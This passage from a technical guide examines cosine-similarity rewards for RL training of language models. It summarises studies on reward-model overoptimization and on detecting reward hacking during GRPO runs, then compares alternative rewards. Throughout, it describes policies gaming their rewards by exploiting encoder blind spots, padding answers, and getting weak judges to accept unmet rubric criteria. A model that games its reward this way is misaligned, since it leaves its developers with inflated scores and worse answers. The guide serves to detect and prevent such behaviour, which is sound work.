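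Another general defense is to update the scorer as the policy changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only some of their training data, so they trained a second model to predict the reward on the rest. This model's accuracy gradually fell during training if they froze it, but not if they kept updating it on the policy's latest critiques. The updates and scoring took 41 seconds per step for the 7-billion-parameter policy and 197 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter one, and they needed a steady supply of examples with human critiques. The cosine reward is attractive partly because it needs no human judgement during training, and updating an encoder in the same way would lose that advantage. It would also change what a given cosine means from one step to the next.

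## Watching a training run for reward hacking

None of these remedies is certain to work, and you can't detect a failure from the average reward alone, because a policy that exploits the reward also raises that average. Someone has to keep comparing the reward with other measures during training.

### Why a rising reward proves nothing by itself

An answer can have a high cosine because it is good or because an encoder error inflates its score, so GRPO selects for these errors as well as for quality.

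Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose the proxy is an answer's quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero. An answer with a proxy score of p then has an expected quality of

p × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1/2, so on average only half of any gain in the proxy is real.

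The fraction of the gain that is real equals the square of the correlation between proxy and quality. If quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 and half the gain is real. At a correlation of 0.5, a quarter would be real. A calibration map already includes this discount, but only for answers like those that people graded.

In this model, quality still rises whenever the proxy does, but more slowly. In practice, quality can fall, because the policy starts writing answers for which the proxy no longer tracks quality. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the original data, a scorer may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

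### A cheap test before training

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect of selecting by cosine without any training. The policy writes n answers to each prompt, a program keeps the one with the highest cosine, and people grade it. If the average grade rises with n, selecting by cosine improves the answers. If the grade stays flat or falls while the cosine rises, the reward is not ready for training.

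In the equal-variance model, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality, the selected answer would beat a random one by these amounts:

| n | Gain in the proxy | Gain in quality | KL from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 3.17 |

The last column shows how far selection moves the distribution of answers away from the policy's own, using the standard formula

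KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL with natural logarithms. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL. For example, if a policy always wrote the same answer, selection would change nothing and the true KL would be 0.

With 100 held-out prompts and 64 answers to each, the encoder has to score 6,400 texts, which takes little compute. People need to grade only the answers selected at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, at most 400 in all.

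If every answer has a grade, the program can average over all possible sets of n answers, which reduces the noise. Suppose four answers, from highest to lowest cosine, have grades of 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Among the six possible pairs, the first answer has the higher cosine in three, the second in two and the third in one. The average grade of the highest-cosine answer in each set is 0.48 for n = 1, 0.52 for n = 2, 0.43 for n = 3 and 0.30 for n = 4. On this prompt, selecting from two answers raises the average grade slightly, but selecting from three or four lowers it because the answer with the highest cosine is poor.

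According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work proved that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL constraint. This supports using the best-of-n test as a stand-in for training, but the KL values from the test don't apply to the training run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score. If grades peak at n = 16, and the answers selected there have an average cosine of 0.91, then 0.91 is a rough warning level for the training run.

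A failed test is a good reason not to start training, but a pass doesn't guarantee a safe run. All the test answers come from the starting policy, and *SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting policy alone cannot predict when hacking will begin. The onset also depends on several parts of the training setup and can differ between runs of the same setup.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Human grading would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold measure. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized language models against these proxies using PPO or best-of-n.

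The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly further optimization erodes it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, and the gain returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000.

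Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and didn't improve the score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of KL only until the information in the proxy's training comparisons runs out. A ready-made encoder has no such comparisons for the task, so anyone using one as a reward can't calculate a safe KL from their formula and has to find the turning point by measuring.

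### Reward hacking under rubric rewards

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked hacking during training. A rubric is a list of criteria for a prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an LLM judge marks as met. Neither this study nor that of Gao and colleagues used a cosine reward, so the numbers may not apply to one, but a builder can copy the design.

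Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test prompts on the same criteria. The panel wasn't fully independent, since GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as both training judges.

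They then looked at the criteria that the training judge accepted at the latest check but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel judges reject. If the training judge newly accepts 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
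|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it never indicated when to stop. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians, did indicate a stopping point. The weak-judge run rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The strong-judge run reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

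Overall quality declined even with the strong judge. In the medical run, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. A held-out judge that only compares answers with the reference could miss this kind of decline, so it should also judge some answers without seeing the reference.

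Each setup had only one training run, and the gold measure was again a panel of models. But on a separate sample, the panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

### What to measure during the run

Checks need to run at a fixed interval on the same held-out prompts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases in an LLM judge and trained a model against it. Hacking began in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478, so a single check partway through could easily come too early or too late.

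The easiest check is to score the same answers with a second encoder, preferably from another developer, that has no effect on training. Different encoders have different score ranges, so changes should be measured in standard deviations of each encoder's starting scores. Suppose the training encoder's average rises from 0.86 to 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.025, while the second encoder's rises from 0.62 to 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The increases are 2 and 0.2 standard deviations, so most of the gain is specific to the training encoder. Even if both averages rise by 2 standard deviations, the answers may be no better, because the two encoders can miss the same negations and wrong numbers.

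An LLM judge can catch some of these shared errors. It should come from a different model family than the policy and any model that wrote the references or supplied part of the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the trained model's score on physicians' criteria fell by 8.2 points under a judge from the same family as the training reward, but by 28.1 under an outside judge. Judges also differ in strictness. Another judge in the same work ranked the models in nearly the same order as the outside judge but gave the untrained model 33.7 points instead of 54.1. The builder should therefore keep the same judge, version and instructions throughout the run and look at changes in the score.

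In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. In their medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. They argue that a constant bias in either judge can't explain this divergence, because it would shift that judge's whole curve without changing its shape. But a judge's errors may change as the policy's style changes, so people still need to grade a sample of answers.

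The samples for human grading should come from steps chosen in advance, such as the start, every 200 steps and the end. Graders can follow the same procedure as before training, seeing answers from different checkpoints in random order without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one. Regrading some answers from earlier rounds shows whether the graders have become stricter. If the difference in grade between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, a sample of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.04 for the mean difference. A drop in the mean grade of less than about 0.08, or two standard errors, could easily be chance.

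A program can also plot simple properties of the text at every check:

- the average length, and the share of answers that exceed the encoder's limit;
- repetition, such as the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared in the same answer;
- the share of answers containing characters from an unexpected script;
- diversity, such as the average cosine distance between answers to the same prompt according to the second encoder.

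Reading early and late answers to the same prompt side by side helps reveal reward hacking. When Wang, Hao and colleagues tested automatic detectors, two that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of six runs. Agents that could compare checkpoints found it in all six, although some misjudged its start by more than a hundred steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares their probability with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. For a cosine reward, the natural equivalent is to put the reference answer in the prompt. The policy might simply copy it, though, so a builder would have to validate this version first.

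### A stopping rule fixed beforehand

Writing down the stopping rule before training reduces the temptation to explain away a drop in the gold measure after watching the reward climb for days. The rule should specify the gold measure, the size of drop that counts, the number of checks that must confirm the drop, and the checkpoint to restore.

For example, the rule might be to stop when the held-out judge's win rate against the starting policy is at least 8 points below its best value at two checks in a row. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two independent win rates has one of about 4, so 8 points is two standard errors. These results are invented:

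| Step | Average cosine | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.88 | 61% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 66% |
| 600 | 0.92 | 57% |
| 800 | 0.93 | 52% |

At step 600, the win rate is 9 points below its best, and at step 800 it is 14 points below. Training stops at step 800, and the builder restores the checkpoint from step 400. If the human grades disagree with the judge, the builder should follow the human grades and find out why they differ before resuming training.

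The selection argument also applies to checkpoints. The 66% at step 400 is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it probably overstates the real improvement. The final figure should come from fresh prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

### Warning signs

Some of these signs have harmless explanations. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers became 2.8 times as long even with the strong judge, while the HealthBench score improved. Stable length doesn't rule out overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length during training did not remove it.

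| Sign | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The training encoder's cosine rises, but the second encoder's doesn't | The policy is exploiting a weakness of the training encoder | Read the answers on which the two encoders disagree most |
| Both encoders' cosines rise, but judge and human grades fall | The encoders share a weakness | Repeat the tests with small factual edits on current answers |
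| The judge's score rises, but human grades fall | The judge rewards the same surface features as the encoder | Try a judge from another family, with and without the reference |
| Answers get longer, but grades don't improve | The policy is padding or writing past the encoder's limit | Shorten the answers and score them again |
| Repetition increases | Repeating a matching point may raise the cosine | Remove the repeats and see whether the cosine drops |
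| Characters from another script appear | The policy is mixing languages | Check for legitimate names and technical terms |
| Cosines with references for other prompts rise as fast as those with the right reference | Answers are becoming vague or generic | Have people grade how specific the answers are |
| Diversity falls and many answers open the same way | The policy has settled on a template, which may or may not be a good one | Compare human grades before and after the fall |
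| The spread of cosines within groups shrinks to the level of the encoder's noise | GRPO is amplifying meaningless differences | Stop, or reduce the weight of these groups |

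## Deciding whether to use this reward or another

A training run can show no warning signs and still produce a worse model than a different reward would have. The best evidence comes from experiments that train the same starting model in several ways. Few of them use a cosine between whole texts, so some of the comparisons involve related metrics such as BERTScore and BLEU.

### Supervised training on the same references

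Anyone who has reference answers can train a model to reproduce them, so a cosine reward should at least beat ordinary supervised training to be worth using. Wang, Wong and Belkin ran the largest test comparing the two. They used three base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, TULU and INFINITY.

One of their measures was AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. These are the rates in percent:

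| Model and dataset | Untrained | Supervised | Cosine, small encoder | Cosine, large encoder | Supervised, then cosine (small encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, TULU | 0.16 | 4.08 | 8.61 | 7.22 | 10.82 |
| Qwen-7B, TULU | 8.98 | 8.28 | 16.43 | 14.23 | 15.72 |
| Qwen-32B, TULU | 5.97 | 14.09 | 19.11 | 20.13 | 19.43 |
| Llama-8B, INFINITY | 0.16 | 14.92 | 11.17 | 10.83 | 24.70 |
| Qwen-7B, INFINITY | 8.98 | 21.01 | 26.34 | 30.36 | 30.73 |
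| Qwen-32B, INFINITY | 5.97 | 37.10 | 35.94 | 42.21 | 45.28 |

The cosine reward outperformed supervised training in nine of the twelve direct comparisons. But on INFINITY it did worse with both encoders for Llama-8B and with the small encoder for Qwen-32B, so the paper's claim of a consistent advantage is too strong. The tables give one score per setup and no error bars, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

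On TULU, part of the cosine policy's lead over the supervised model comes from the correction for length. The supervised Qwen-7B wrote answers 1.6 times as long as those of the policy trained with the small encoder. Without the correction, the supervised model won 6.74% of comparisons and the cosine policy 8.14%, and both did worse than the untrained model, which won 9.70%.

Cosine training also did little to improve how well Llama-8B follows explicit instructions. On IFEval, which tests requests that a program can check, such as a word limit, Llama-8B scored 17.99 before training and 58.39 after supervised training on TULU, but only 20.62 or 13.67 after cosine training, depending on the encoder. A plausible reason is that an answer can break a word limit and still mean nearly the same as the reference. Qwen-7B rose from 41.97 to between 53.60 and 57.43 in its four cosine runs. The difference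 between the two models fits Wieting and colleagues' suspicion, from their work on translation, that such a reward needs a model that can already do the task tolerably well.

Of 18 standard benchmarks, including IFEval, the cosine reward with the small encoder beat supervised training on 9 to 16, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these wins mean only that cosine training changed the model less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-8B scored 65.40 before training on TULU, 65.03 after cosine training and 57.01 after supervised training. For this model, the supervised runs used a learning rate 30 times as high as the cosine runs, which may explain much of the drop.

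Supervised training followed by the cosine reward beat supervised training alone in all six combinations, which is the most consistent result. But the combined runs also trained for longer, and the tables include no run that used the same extra compute for more supervised training.

Chang and colleagues included such a run in their experiments with BLEU, and it changed the conclusion. They trained with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or an 8-billion-parameter reward model that predicts human preferences. One pass of supervised training over these prompts makes about 156 updates, compared with 1,250 for GRPO, so they also ran supervised training for 1,250 updates. The scores are averages over four benchmarks graded by an LLM judge.

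| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | Not run |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

GRPO with a BLEU reward looks better than one pass of supervised training for both Qwen models. After equal numbers of updates, supervised training does better on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama, which had already had a round of supervised training before the experiment. GRPO also used more compute for the same number of updates because it generates eight answers per prompt.

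The Tibetan study had a similar outcome on translation, though not on headlines. It therefore makes sense to train on the references first, long enough for a fair baseline, and then test whether adding a cosine reward improves the results.

### Exact matching on short tasks

Plashchinsky compared a cosine reward with a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. GPT-2 Small learned to mix colors, name antonyms and sort words into categories, while GPT-2 Large learned to copy text and to turn positive sentences into negative ones. A stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the references, and each run used 100,000 outputs.

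The 0-or-1 reward stayed near zero on all five tasks because GPT-2 almost never produced a correct output and so had almost nothing to learn from. The cosine reward rose to 0.7–0.8 for antonyms, 0.35–0.5 for categories and 0.6–0.8 for copying. The policy's entropy collapsed on the sentiment-reversal task, as described earlier.

These curves are good evidence that a graded reward can help a weak policy start learning. They don't show how often the policy was right, because partial credit puts the two rewards on different scales. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so a policy that repeats "hot" might still get a fairly high cosine with the reference "cold". A perfect copy would score 1, so an average of 0.6 to 0.8 on the copying task means that many copies still contained errors. Counting exact matches from both policies, or comparing the results with supervised training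 on the same references, would be a more direct test.

### Word overlap on exam explanations

*Shaping Explanations* has the most useful comparison for a cosine reward because it changes only the reward between training runs. The task was to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, with tutors' explanations as references. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on textbooks and the references, then with GRPO for 1,000 steps.

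The reward for the explanation was the difference of cosines described earlier, ROUGE-L, the sum of the two, or a score from an LLM judge. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Every version also rewarded a correct final answer and the right format.

Three language models then compared pairs of explanations for questions in logic, mathematics and physics, without knowing which model had written which. The results are Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a single number. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of D points should win a share of comparisons equal to

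1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Training | Elo | Expected win rate of the cosine policy against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1554.4 | |
| Cosine and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 51.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 1507.1 | 56.8% |
| Textbooks and supervised training only | 1484.7 | 59.9% |
| LLM judge | 1480.6 | 60.5% |
| Baseline model | 1466.8 | 62.3% |

The result against the combined reward is only slightly better than an even split. The reliability of the larger leads is hard to judge because the paper's caption describes the error bars as the range across the three judges, while its text describes them as the range across three runs. Those runs appear to repeat only the evaluation, so they wouldn't show how much the result varies between training runs.

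The choice of reward barely affected the accuracy of the final answers. Accuracy was 0.581 with the cosine reward and 0.580 with either ROUGE-L or the LLM judge, compared with 0.465 for the baseline. The cosine reward's advantage was in other language models' ratings of the explanations, and no human graders confirmed it.

Reward scale may also have affected the ranking, because the paper stretches the cosine difference before adding it to the other rewards but doesn't describe doing this for ROUGE-L. The LLM judge's poor result is even weaker evidence about LLM judges in general, because the method description doesn't identify the judge or give its instructions.

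### A scorer trained on quality ratings

Li and colleagues trained PrefBERT on human ratings to score an answer against its reference. The model has 150 million parameters, and its training set had about 19,000 examples.

Li and colleagues used it to train two instruction-tuned Qwen models on about 29,500 prompts made up of questions from a Reddit forum (ELI5), general instructions (Alpaca) and requests for longer texts (LongForm). Other runs used BERTScore, ROUGE-L or a 3-billion-parameter reward model that predicts human preferences without a reference. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. For the larger Qwen model, four of the authors also rated answers without knowing which model had written them.

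| Training | 1.5B policy, GPT-4 rating | 3B policy, GPT-4 rating | 3B policy, human rating | 3B policy, average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Preference reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Supervised | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

PrefBERT was the only reward that clearly improved the policy in both GPT-4 and human ratings. The human ratings need some caution because the raters were authors and the printed averages are inconsistent. PrefBERT's overall rating is 3.36, but its ratings on the three datasets range from 3.5 to 3.6. If the dataset ratings are right, its lead was larger than the overall rating suggests.

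Training raised the 3B policy's BERTScore reward by about 0.25, but GPT-4 rated its answers slightly lower than before and people saw almost no change. The answers were often generic. For example, when asked to sort three AI technologies into categories, policies trained on BERTScore or ROUGE-L tended to define each technology instead.

With PrefBERT as the reward, the share of answers with structured formatting, such as lists and headings, rose from 29% to 81%. The raters often found these answers easier to read, but a reward that favors formatting could eventually favor it over content. A builder can also check how much PrefBERT relies on the reference by scoring answers against references for other prompts. If the scores hardly change, they mostly reflect style.

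None of these runs used a cosine between whole texts, so BERTScore is the nearest stand-in. The answers averaged 185 words, and the cosine might do better or worse than BERTScore at that length.

### Why similarity helps in some experiments and hurts in others

Rewarding BLEU improved every model that Chang and colleagues trained with it, while rewarding BERTScore and ROUGE-L made Li and colleagues' small policy much worse. The choice of metric probably doesn't explain the difference, since Chang and colleagues got comparable results with BERTScore and BLEU. The two studies differed more in their starting models and references.

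Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no instruction training. Training with BLEU as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.3 to 44.6, still below the official instruction-tuned version's 51.2. Li and colleagues started from official instruction-tuned versions, which may already have written better answers than some of the references.

The results on individual datasets support this explanation. The ELI5 references are casual Reddit posts, and Li and colleagues suspect that many are of low quality or wrong. GPT-4 rated 49.2% of the 1.5B policy's ELI5 answers 4 or higher before training, 0.9% after training with BERTScore, and 2.6% after supervised training. On Alpaca, where a language model wrote the references, the share fell less, from 47.4% to 17.4% with BERTScore and to 37.9% with supervised training. Training with PrefBERT, which used the same references, raised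 the share on both datasets, presumably because PrefBERT had learned what people rate highly as well as what resembles the reference.

A builder can test for this problem before training by asking graders to compare the policy's answers with the references, without telling them which is which. If graders prefer the policy's answers at least half the time, a similarity reward will often penalize the better answer. In *Shaping Explanations*, a model that had already been through several rounds of training still improved, but the paper used explanations written by tutors for a narrow set of exam subjects.

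The choice of prompts also matters. Chang and colleagues ranked prompts by how closely the untrained model's answers matched the references, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts from different parts of the ranking. The average score was 45.3 with the worst-matching prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the best-matching ones, below the untrained model's 34.3. A builder using cosine similarity as the reward could remove prompts with poor references, then rank the rest in the same way.

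Long references can also cancel the benefit of training. A policy trained with Gemini's references, which were much longer than typical answers, scored 34.6, compared with 45.3 for one trained with the original Tulu references.

Even with a single reference, training with BLEU improved Qwen2.5-7B almost as much as training with the reward model on the creative part of one benchmark. Its score rose from 51.3 to 66.7 with BLEU and to 67.2 with the reward model. An LLM judge graded these answers too, so a loss of originality might have gone unnoticed.

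### Preference models, LLM judges and rubrics

A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have picked the better one. It scores an answer without a reference, which suits questions with many good answers.

Its best-documented weakness is that it can teach a policy to write overly long answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the policy was writing answers of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, by step 60, which added about ten hours to training. GPT-4 rated this policy 3.99, the highest of any trained model. People rated it 2.55, well below the untrained model, so a team relying on GPT-4 alone would have chosen the wrong policy.

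Chang and colleagues' preference model did better in runs that capped answers at 512 tokens. Two members of the team compared 120 pairs of answers from policies trained with BLEU and with the preference model. One rated the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 means chance and 1 perfect agreement), so the two policies were probably similar in quality. In an automatic check of individual claims, the BLEU policy's answers were more accurate on two of three question sets and about equal on the third, but this check doesn't test whether an answer addresses the question.

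A reference-based score can also be combined with a preference model. Chang and colleagues put BLEU and the preference model's score on the same scale and averaged them. The average matched users' choices more often than either score alone. They didn't train a policy on it, but it is promising because the reference could discourage answers that are much too long.

An LLM judge is more flexible because it can take the question, the reference and instructions about what matters. It can in principle detect that "oxygen" is the wrong gas in an otherwise fluent answer. It needs a lot of compute, since a large model has to process every sampled answer and write a verdict. If the judge is biased toward long answers, as GPT-4 apparently was in Li and colleagues' evaluation, training on its scores will teach the policy to write them.

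A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For the bread example, the criteria might be that the answer names carbon dioxide, says that gluten traps the gas, and makes no false claim. A paraphrase can meet all three, while the answer that names oxygen instead fails at least the first. Someone has to write criteria for every prompt, and the reward still depends on the judge. In the medical and science runs described earlier, a weak judge marked many criteria as met that stronger judges marked as unmet.

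### Verifiers

A verifier decides whether an answer matches the reference, given the question. It needs a reference with a definite answer, so it works better for "What is the boiling point?" than for "How should I prepare for an interview?"

*AutoVerifier* (2026) describes the weaknesses of the existing types of verifier. Programs with fixed rules miss equivalent answers that are written differently. Trained verifiers handle formulas, sequences and answers with several parts better, but nobody can read or edit the criteria they have learned. If a trained verifier accepts the wrong unit, its builder can't fix this by correcting a line of code, and may have to retrain it or add a separate check.

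### The probability of the reference answer

Another approach, used by VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is to score the policy's reasoning with the policy itself. The policy writes its reasoning but not its final answer. A program then adds the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the policy assigns to that answer given its reasoning.

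This reward has a simple connection to exact matching. If the policy answers y with probability p(y), and only the reference y* earns a point, the average reward is

Σ p(y) × [y = y*] = p(y*),

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is which gas makes bread rise, and after some reasoning the policy would write "carbon dioxide" with probability 0.6. Exact matching gives it a 1 in 60% of samples and a 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives it 0.6 every time, so the reward has the same average without the noise from sampling the answer.

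VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, but weights this part by the same probability. Zhou and colleagues explain why with an example in which the reasoning ends in seven apples but the correct answer is six. Some earlier methods would train the policy at full weight to write "6" after this reasoning, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this example little weight because "6" is improbable at that point.

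They compared VeriFree with a trained verifier on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. Its version of the reward also deducted 0.5 for a wrong format and up to 0.5 for an answer whose length differed from the reference's. This is the accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test:

| Policy | Before training | Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
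| Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

The two rewards did about equally well, and VeriFree doesn't need a second model in memory. But all the reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, and the method is much less suitable for long ones, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a seven-token answer has a probability of 0.21 and a 100-token answer about 0.0000000002. Averaging the token probabilities would keep the reward in a usable range, but the reward would no longer equal the average result of exact matching.

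The reward also gives no credit for other correct wordings. Suppose the reference answer is "carbon dioxide" and the policy's reasoning leads it to write "CO2" with probability 0.8 and "carbon dioxide" with probability 0.15. Its answer is right 95% of the time, but the reward is only 0.15. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, the results improved slightly. The effect may be larger for questions that people can answer in many ways, which are also the questions where a cosine reward is most attractive.

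### Cost and main weakness

Chang and colleagues timed several scorers on a single example. BLEU took 0.0048 seconds, or 0.0008 with a faster program, while the 8-billion-parameter reward model took 0.0393 seconds and a 27-billion-parameter one took 0.0732. At these speeds, scoring the 8,192 answers in one of Wang and colleagues' batches one at a time would take about 7 seconds with the faster BLEU program, 5 minutes with the 8-billion-parameter model and 10 minutes with the 27-billion-parameter model. Scoring many answers at once shortens all these times.

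References also cost money, though those written by models can be inexpensive. Chang and colleagues spent about $352 in total on references from several commercial models for 50,000 prompts. References written by experts, or the thousands of human ratings needed for a new scorer, would cost far more.

| Reward | What the builder has to provide | Work per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
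| Exact match | A short reference | Almost none | Rejects other correct wordings |
| BLEU | A reference of similar length | Counting words | Misses paraphrases; agreed poorly with users on mathematics |
| Cosine | A reference and an encoder | One pass through the encoder | Misses negations, swapped roles and wrong numbers |
| Scorer such as PrefBERT | A reference and thousands of rated answers, or a ready-made scorer | One pass through a small model | May favor formatting; needs testing on new kinds of question |
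| Preference reward model | Preference data or a ready-made model | One pass through a larger model | Often favors long answers |
| Trained verifier | A short reference and a verifier | One verdict | Has criteria that nobody can inspect |
| Probability of the reference | A short reference | One pass through the policy | Penalizes other wordings; shrinks with length |
| LLM judge | Instructions and, if possible, a reference | One written verdict from a large model | May favor length and style |
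| Rubric | Criteria for every prompt and a judge | One or more verdicts | Fails if the judge accepts unmet criteria |

### Choosing a reward

No experiment has compared all these rewards, so the recommendations in this table are judgements based on partial evidence. Supervised training is the baseline in every row where references exist.

| Answer length | Valid answers | Cost of a factual error | Budget | Where to start |
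|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name, number or option | One | Any | Any | Exact match, after converting units and formats |
| A few words | One, with little variation in wording | Low | Small | The probability of the reference |
| Up to a sentence | One, in many wordings | High | Medium | A verifier that also gets the question, with human checks |
| A sentence to a paragraph | A few, in many wordings | Low | Small | Supervised training, then the cosine reward if it passes the tests |
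| Several paragraphs | Many | Low | Small | Supervised training, then a ready-made scorer such as PrefBERT |
| Several paragraphs | Many | Low | Large | A preference reward model with a limit on length |
| Several paragraphs | Few, because certain facts must appear | High | Large | A rubric with a strong judge, and grading by experts |
| Several paragraphs | Any number | High | Small | Supervised training on references that an expert has checked |
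| A story or poem | Very many | Low | Any | A preference reward model, with BLEU as a cheap alternative to test |

Suppose a software company has 5,000 customer questions, each with an answer of about 80 words written by its support staff. It wants to train a small base model, and a wrong menu name would be annoying but harmless. The cosine reward is a reasonable candidate. The company should first train on the staff's answers, then sample several new answers per question and check whether the cosine ranks them as the staff would. If the rankings agree, and the staff still prefer their own answers to the model's, a short run with the cosine reward is worth trying.

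If some questions are about deleting data, an answer that leaves out a "not" could do real damage, and an encoder may give it nearly the same embedding as the correct answer. The company should keep those questions out of the cosine-reward run and either write a rubric for them or have the model return the staff's answer word for word.
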